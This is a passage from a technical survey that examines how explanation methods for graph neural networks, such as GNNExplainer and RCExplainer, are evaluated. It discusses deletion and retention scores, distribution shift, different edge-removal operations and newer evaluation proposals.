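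Llorente and colleagues needed 3,069 seconds to explain all 2,708 papers in Cora with GNNExplainer, or about 1.1 seconds each. At that rate, PubMed would take more than six hours. If two papers that share a neighbour are explained at once, the gradients from both predictions add up and the neighbour gets one mixed score. To avoid this, the team split the graph into parts, copied the missing neighbours into each part, and explained one paper per part at a time. With 128 parts, the time on Cora fell to 128 seconds, but the copies made the graph almost 29 times as large.

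RCExplainer's trained network avoids most of this work, which could be a real advantage on PubMed if the training itself doesn't take too long.

The speed experiment also suggests that GNNExplainer's explanations vary between runs. When the team copied every missing neighbour, the parallel version should have given explanations identical to the original's. Yet in 72 to 77 percent of explanations, at least one node's importance, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by more than 0.2. In 28 to 33 percent, at least one changed by more than 0.5. The most likely reason is GNNExplainer's random starting mask.

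These percentages make the typical change sound larger than it is, because a single unstable node is enough to count the whole explanation as unstable. Only 1.3 to 1.6 percent of individual node scores moved by more than 0.5. Still, about three in ten papers had a neighbour that switched between fairly important and fairly unimportant, apparently only because the random start changed. A comparison based on one run of GNNExplainer could easily reflect that run more than the method.

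### What a fair test would need

A direct comparison of GNNExplainer and RCExplainer on citation graphs would not be difficult to run. Both methods should explain the same trained model on the same papers, and RCExplainer's network should be trained on other papers. Researchers should also report the model's accuracy and confirm that it uses citation links at all.

Researchers comparing explainers on these graphs should first delete all the links around each paper and record which predictions change. This provides the node-only baseline and identifies papers for which links certainly matter. If 22.5 percent of predictions change, as in the GSPELL experiment, a sample of 100 papers contains only about 22 such papers, and finding 200 of them would require a sample of roughly 900. Researchers should report scores for this group separately, because differences between explainers would mostly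 disappear in an average over all papers. They should still test the remaining papers, because some may change class when only the links supporting their original class are removed.

Both explainers give each link a weight, so the researchers can rank the links and keep the same number from each list, for example the top two, five and ten. Otherwise, RCExplainer's threshold of 0.5 and GNNExplainer's chosen size would give explanations of different lengths. For each length, the researchers need retention and deletion scores, in both label and probability form, and the same scores for randomly chosen links from the same neighbourhood. GNNExplainer's feature mask should be off in this part of the test because RCExplainer has no equivalent.

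A fair comparison needs at least two versions of RCExplainer, one with the published $\lambda$ of 0.85 and one that gives more weight to changing the prediction. GNNExplainer's penalties need the same amount of tuning, on papers that the final test doesn't use. Each method should run with at least five random seeds, which means new starting masks for GNNExplainer and retraining RCExplainer's own network. Without retraining, RCExplainer would look perfectly stable because the same trained network gives the same answer every time.

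## What deletion and retention scores measure (2022 to 2026)

Even a fair test on citation graphs would have to rely on retention and deletion scores. Both use a model's output on a cut graph as evidence about its prediction for the whole graph. Critics have questioned this inference because a model may behave oddly on graphs with missing parts, researchers cut graphs in different ways, and an explanation can score well for reasons unrelated to the prediction.

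### Graphs unlike the training data

Deletion and retention scores apply a GNN to fragments of graphs, although it was trained on whole graphs, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the NO₂ group that can make a molecule mutagenic has only two bonds. Training on whole molecules does little to determine how a model will classify two bonds on their own.

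Testing the model on graphs unlike its training data can ruin both scores for paper P. Suppose the model never trained on a paper with fewer than three links and happens to assign every such paper to class B. It still adds up the messages for papers with three or more links. Keeping only *a* and *b*, the two links that support class A, now gives B, so a correct explanation gets a retention score of 0. Deleting *c* and *d*, the two links that count against A, also gives B, so a wrong explanation gets a perfect deletion score. In label form, the two pairs get identical retention and deletion scores.

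Zheng and colleagues found a similar case in a real set of molecules. For one mutagenic compound, they compared the known chemical group with a deliberately wrong explanation. The wrong explanation scored better on both measures, with a higher deletion drop (0.697 against 0.619) and a far lower retention drop (−0.030 against 0.627).

*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) found that such fragments, though taken from toxic molecules, had embeddings closer to those of non-toxic molecules. A model may classify these fragments as non-toxic simply because small graphs are unlike its training data.

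The shift should affect the retention score more than the deletion score when explanations are short. If an explanation contains two of a molecule's 31 bonds, deleting it removes two bonds, while keeping only the explanation removes 29. The shift may also be milder on citation graphs than on molecules, because papers in CiteSeer have few links and the training data therefore includes many papers with only one or two. Neither study measured the shift on a citation graph.

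*Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanations need not stay close to the training data, because models in finance and health care often receive unfamiliar graphs and users need explanations for those too. On this view, a model's unusual output for a graph with parts removed is still a fact about the model. It is, but it doesn't show why the model classified the whole graph as it did.

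### Fine-tuning the model on cut graphs

GInX-Eval deals with the shift by letting the model get used to cut graphs. The explainer first ranks the edges of every graph. For each fraction $t$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the procedure deletes the top $t$ of the edges from all training and test graphs. It then fine-tunes the model on the cut training graphs, which means training it further from its existing parameters, and measures its accuracy on the cut test graphs:

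$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{accuracy}(t)$$

A high score means that the deleted edges contained information the model could not replace. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more credit when accuracy falls early:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t = 0, 0.1, \ldots, 0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1) - \mathrm{GInX}(t)\big)$$

If deleting the first tenth of the edges lowers accuracy by 0.3, that drop adds 0.30 to EdgeRank. The same drop adds only 0.06 if it happens as the share of deleted edges rises from 80 to 90 percent.

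Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial graphs containing either a house or a grid. They used two artificial explainers: Truth, which ranked the edges of that shape first, and Inverse, which ranked them last. Without fine-tuning, the model lost accuracy even when the deleted edges were those Inverse ranked first, which were irrelevant to the class. With fine-tuning, accuracy stayed the same for Inverse and fell sharply for Truth. Part of the accuracy loss without fine-tuning therefore came from the graphs being unfamiliar to the model.

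The procedure also changed GNNExplainer's rank. Gradient methods generally did better than GNNExplainer on the ordinary retention score, but GNNExplainer did better on the GInX score for every dataset except Benzene, a set of molecules. GNNExplainer also had one of the better EdgeRank scores.

This is weaker support for GNNExplainer than it sounds, because random deletion did about as well as Truth on all datasets except Benzene. A few random deletions can break a motif, which may affect the model as much as removing the whole motif. A method that matches Truth on this test may therefore be no better than chance.

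*GInX-Eval* reports contradictory results for RCExplainer. It first lists RCExplainer among the methods that are no better than random, but later says that it performs well on the GInX score and ranks edges poorly. If the later account is right, GNNExplainer ranks edges better than RCExplainer, but these tests covered only graph classification.

Testing a fine-tuned model gives good evidence about the original model only when accuracy falls sharply. If the original model had ignored the deleted edges, it would already classify the cut graphs well, and fine-tuning should not make it worse. A large fall in accuracy therefore suggests that the original model used at least some of those edges. If accuracy stays high, however, the fine-tuned model may have switched to other evidence, as the retrained networks in GNNX-Bench could have done.

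The pattern of deletions can also reveal a graph's class. If an explainer deletes the NO₂ bonds from mutagenic molecules and arbitrary bonds from harmless ones, the fine-tuned model could learn to tell the classes apart by which bonds are missing. Accuracy would then stay high even though the explainer had found the right bonds.

Fine-tuning at every deletion level for every explainer also takes a lot of compute. Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for checking other scores rather than for routine use.

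### Removing a few edges at random

Zheng and colleagues leave the model alone and make smaller cuts. Let $E_\alpha(\cdot)$ be a random sample that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$. Their scores, which they call robust fidelity, are

$$\text{deletion drop}_{\alpha_1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(G^i) - p_i(G^i \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S^i))\big]$$

$$\text{retention drop}_{\alpha_2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(G^i) - p_i(S^i \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G^i \setminus S^i))\big]$$

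where $p_i$ is the probability of the labelled class. The first score deletes only part of the explanation, and the second keeps the explanation together with most of the other edges. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary scores. Zheng and colleagues use 0.1 and 0.9, with 50 random samples per explanation.

Deleting fewer links solves the problem in the example with P by giving the right pair, *a* and *b*, the higher score. Deleting one link from this pair leaves three links, which the model can handle, and lowers the probability of A by 0.251. Deleting one link from the pair *c*, *d* raises the probability by 0.011.

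To test the scores, the team damaged planted motifs by deleting some of their edges and adding edges from elsewhere in the graph. A good score should get steadily worse as the damage increases. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the amount of damage. The ideal correlation is −1 for deletion and +1 for retention.

| Model and dataset | Deletion, ordinary | Deletion, robust | Retention, ordinary | Retention, robust |
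|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, mutagenic molecules | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
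| GIN, mutagenic molecules | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The improvement is large in most rows. On the two node classification datasets, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, the ordinary scores are often close to useless, while the robust scores rank the damaged explanations almost perfectly.

On Tree-Grid with the GIN, all four scores rank the explanations in the reverse of the order expected from the planted grid. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on this task, but its test accuracy is 0.97, higher than the GCN's 0.94. Another possibility is that the GIN doesn't use the whole grid. In that case, the scores may accurately reflect what the model uses, and the planted grid is the wrong standard for judging explanations of it.

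The choice of $\alpha_1$ is a more general weakness. On Tree-Cycles with the GCN, the correlation for deletion became positive, which is the wrong sign, once $\alpha_1$ rose above 0.2. The team could see this because they knew the planted answer, but a researcher working on Cora would have no such check.

Short explanations cause another problem. If an explanation has two edges and each has a 10 percent chance of deletion, 81 percent of the samples delete neither edge. The score then depends on the other 19 percent, and only 1 percent of all samples delete both edges. This is a serious problem for evaluating RCExplainer, which is designed to find edges that change the prediction together.

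Robust fidelity doesn't change GNNExplainer's rank, because the experiment scored damaged motifs and not the output of real explainers.

*F-Fidelity* (2025), from the same group, adds fine-tuning. Before scoring any explanation, it trains the model further on inputs with randomly hidden parts, and it also hides parts at random during scoring. Every explainer is therefore scored with the same fine-tuned model, and the deletions can't reveal the class as they might in GInX-Eval. But the scores still apply to the fine-tuned model, which may use different evidence from the original. The paper tests the method on images, time series and text, so it doesn't provide a new ranking of GNNExplainer either.

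### What counts as removing an edge

Bajaj and colleagues ran into a different problem when they compared RCExplainer with SubgraphX. The SubgraphX paper had measured the method's deletion score by setting the features of the selected nodes to zero, which left the edges in place, so messages could still travel through those nodes. When Bajaj and colleagues blocked the messages on the selected edges instead, SubgraphX's score dropped significantly.

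Blocking the edges inside a selected subgraph does not keep its nodes out of message passing completely, although they argue that it does and is therefore the proper test. The edges connecting the subgraph to the rest of the graph stay open, and the selected atoms keep their features, which can still contribute when the model combines all nodes into one embedding. Setting features to zero erases the atoms but leaves the paths through them, while blocking edges does roughly the reverse. SubgraphX's low rank in that comparison therefore depends partly on how nodes are removed, and its designers had chosen a different method.

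Amara and colleagues found that retention scores for other explainers also depend on whether the unselected edges are cut out of the graph or given a weight of zero. They measured retention both ways, and the three best methods differed between the two versions on every dataset except Benzene.

In 2026, Di Mauro and colleagues worked out when removing an edge from the graph (*structural deletion*) gives the same result as setting its message to zero (*message suppression*). Only structural deletion makes the model recompute everything that depends on the graph's structure.

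Suppose a node has three neighbours in a layer that multiplies each message by one over the number of neighbours. Two edges are removed, and the message on the remaining edge is 6. After structural deletion, the node has one neighbour, so the message contributes 6. After message suppression, the node still has three neighbours, so the message contributes 2. The removed edges contribute nothing in either case, so the difference comes entirely from how the layer scales the remaining message.

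For layers that add up weighted messages, the difference at node $v$ in the first layer is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus U} \big[c_{uv}(E \setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi_{uv}$$

where $U$ is the set of removed edges, $\psi_{uv}$ is the message from $u$ to $v$, and $c_{uv}$ is its weight, which may depend on the edges present. In the example, $\Delta_v = (1 - 1/3) \times 6 = 4$.

The two operations always agree if adding a zero message does not change the model's result and the weights do not depend on which other edges exist. The table shows the largest difference in class scores that the team found on a small graph with untrained models.

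| Model | Zero messages change nothing | Weights independent of other edges | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | no | yes | 0.410 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 (an attention network) | yes | no | 0.715 |

The GCN case matters most for citation graphs, where GCNs are a standard model. A GCN gives a paper's own features a weight of $1/d$, where $d$ is its number of links plus one, so P, with four links, has a weight of 1/5. Structural deletion of *a* and *b* raises this weight to 1/3, while message suppression leaves it at 1/5. Structural deletion therefore makes the paper's own text count for two thirds more in that layer, which makes the predicted class harder to change if the text already supports it.

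### GNNExplainer under both operations

An explainer also either deletes edges or suppresses messages when it builds an explanation. GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric multiplies messages by the mask after the model has set their weights, which corresponds to suppressing messages. If a benchmark then deletes edges from the graph, it tests the explanation with a different operation from the one that produced it.

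To see how much this matters, Di Mauro and colleagues first used Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients as edges go from absent to fully present. They produced one edge ranking for each operation and scored both rankings with both operations. Each score was the area under a curve showing how much the output changed as they removed the top-ranked edges, up to half of all edges.

The comparison covered eleven combinations of dataset and model, eight with a GCN and three with a GATv2. In nine of them, each ranking did better under the operation used to build it, so changing how the test removed edges could reverse the winner. For example, on the Mutagenicity molecules with a GCN, the ranking built with structural deletion led by 0.892 when the test used structural deletion and trailed by 0.222 when it used message suppression. On the GIN models, which served as a control, the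 two tests agreed to within 0.00001.

The team then scored each of GNNExplainer's edge rankings with both operations. The scores differed in seven of the eleven combinations when measured by the logit (the raw class score before the softmax) and in nine when measured by the probability. The table gives five of the combinations. A positive value means the score was higher under message suppression.

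| Dataset and model | Difference in logit | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | 0.363 | −0.029 |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | −0.457 | −0.037 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.209 | 0.057 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | −0.598 | −0.014 |
| MUTAG, GATv2 | −0.007 (unclear) | −0.001 (unclear) |

The direction varies, so no simple correction can convert one kind of score into the other. On BA-2Motifs, it also depends on whether the output is the logit or the probability. These results are for GNNExplainer run with 100 steps and five random starts per graph. Different starts often gave only weakly related rankings. In a separate trial, the rankings had not reliably settled even after 1,600 steps.

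Di Mauro and colleagues also compared GNNExplainer with SubgraphX, using structural deletion and the same number of edges for each method. Deleting GNNExplainer's edges changed the predicted class more often than deleting SubgraphX's in seven of nine completed combinations. On Mutagenicity with a GCN, the gap was 7.2 percentage points, but tests that kept only the explanation showed no clear difference between the methods. Di Mauro and colleagues do not treat these results as a general ranking.

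All of these experiments used graph classification. The argument about weights applies equally to node classifiers, but nobody has shown how large the effect is on Cora or CiteSeer. The study did not include RCExplainer.

The proposed remedy is for researchers to report which operation they used, which output they measured, which class they tracked and whether they removed both directions of an edge. The research question sometimes determines the operation. Structural deletion is suited to "What if P had not cited this paper?", and message suppression to "Does the model use this paper's message?" When the question doesn't determine the operation, researchers should test both. These practices make results easier to interpret, but testing both operations can leave a benchmark with two rankings and no overall winner.

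### High scores without an explanation

Even if researchers agreed on how to remove edges, the measures would still disagree. Azzolin and colleagues showed in 2025 that faithfulness measures are not interchangeable. According to the summary by Di Mauro and colleagues, they constructed explanations in 2026 that score well without explaining the model.

For example, suppose a model predicts "mutagenic" if it finds an NO₂ group and "harmless" otherwise. For a harmless molecule, any one bond is a perfect factual explanation, because the model also predicts "harmless" when given only that bond. An explainer could return the first bond in the data file and get a perfect retention score on every harmless molecule. The actual reason for the prediction is that the molecule has no NO₂ group, and no subgraph can show that absence.

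*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* points out that for some classifiers, a summary built from many such subgraphs is also uninformative. In the example, the summary would show only which bonds the explainer tends to pick.

Every explanation of a harmless molecule gets a deletion score of 0, because no deletion makes the molecule mutagenic. Every explanation also gets the maximum retention score. If half the molecules in a dataset are harmless, half the scores in an average don't depend on the explainer.

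The disagreement also shows up in real experiments. Amara and colleagues scored Truth, the artificial explainer that returns the planted or annotated answer, and found that its retention score was only about 0.5 out of 1 on every dataset with known answers except Benzene. On BA-2Motifs, random edges had the highest retention score. On MNISTbin, a dataset of handwritten digit images converted to graphs, the highest score belonged to Inverse, which ranks the right edges last.

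Distribution shift could explain some of this, and so could models that don't use the planted answer. The retention score alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes. Still, a method's rank by retention may be unrelated to how well it finds the relevant edges.

### Why researchers keep using the scores

Retention and deletion scores don't require a known correct explanation, so researchers can use them on citation graphs. They also test the trained model directly. If deleting an edge changes the predicted class, the model's output depends on that edge under deletion.

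A counterfactual explanation claims little more than that deleting certain edges changes the model's prediction. Distribution shift can make such a result less interesting, but not false. Objections like distribution shift are more damaging when someone uses the score to argue that those edges were the reason for the original prediction.

The scores can also expose gross failures if the comparison includes random edges. The taxonomic survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which shares its main title with the experimental survey discussed earlier, made this comparison at sparsities of 0.6 and 0.7. Most explainers did better than random edges, but DeepLift, a method designed for other kinds of neural network, did worse on BA-Shapes and BA-Motifs. On datasets of sentences labelled by sentiment, every method beat random edges on both retention and deletion.

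This shows that the scores usually separate explainers from random choice, which is a weaker claim than the survey's conclusion that the scores are correct. The scores may still fail to separate two decent explainers from each other, which is necessary for ranking them. A very bad result, such as GNNExplainer's retention drop on Cora in Yu and colleagues' experiment, is easier to use because researchers can tell from it that something went wrong.

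### New proposals in 2026

*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) proposes a standard set of ten measures in place of one or two scores. Two compare explanations with known answers where these exist. Five apply to explanations of single predictions: sufficiency, necessity, robustness to changes in nodes, robustness to changes in edges, and consistency between runs. The other three apply to explanations of a model as a whole.

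Their review of earlier work shows that criticism of the scores has spread slowly. Of the 19 papers in their table, 16 measured some form of sufficiency, and only two of those, *Zorro* and the paper on robust fidelity, accounted for distribution shift.

A shared list would make it harder for researchers to report only the measures on which their method wins. But ten measures produce a ranking only if someone decides how much each one counts. Proszewska and Siddharth also leave out sparsity because they say it favours short explanations over faithful ones. That is a reasonable objection to sparsity as a goal, but without a size limit the whole graph can again get a perfect retention score. Their case study covers graph kernel networks, which compare parts of a graph with learned patterns, so it doesn't settle how GNNExplainer and RCExplainer compare.

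*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* uses a consistency check. It studies networks that select an explanation as part of making a prediction. The check applies the network to its own explanation and looks at whether it selects the same edges again. On BA-2Motifs, the edges whose scores changed were mainly ones outside the planted motif. The paper therefore lowers the score $m$ of an edge according to how much it changed, $\Delta s$:

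$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,\Delta s)\,m\big)$$

With $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.9 to 0.4 on the second pass ends up at 0.45, while an edge that stays at 0.8 keeps its score and now ranks higher. The correction adds only about 4 to 6 percent to the computing time. Consistency is an easy test for explainers to pass, though, because a method that always returns the same arbitrary edge would pass it. GNNExplainer might fail it simply because it starts from a random mask.

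A more radical proposal drops the question of how the original model behaves on cut graphs. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* trains a new GNN that learns to rely on the nodes an explainer selected. During training, a penalty discourages the new model from responding to any other nodes. The test data then differ from the training data in some property, such as molecular weight. If the explainer found the true causes of the label, the new model should cope better with this change than an ordinary GNN does:

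$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy of guided GNN} - \text{accuracy of ordinary GNN}}{\text{accuracy of ordinary GNN}} \times 100\%$$

An improvement from 0.70 to 0.77, for instance, gives a score of 10 percent. The study calculated this score for eight explainers, four GNN architectures, and two artificial and two molecular datasets, which required training 11,200 models. Repeating the test for every new explainer would take a lot of computation.

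The score measures whether an explanation matches the causes of the label in the *data*, whereas Ying and colleagues set out in 2019 to explain the model's predictions. Suppose a model tells houses from cycles by average degree, as one network in Fontanesi and colleagues' study seems to have done. A faithful explainer would report the nodes with many links. A new GNN guided by those nodes might do badly once the graphs change, and the explainer would then get a low score even though it correctly revealed the model's shortcut.
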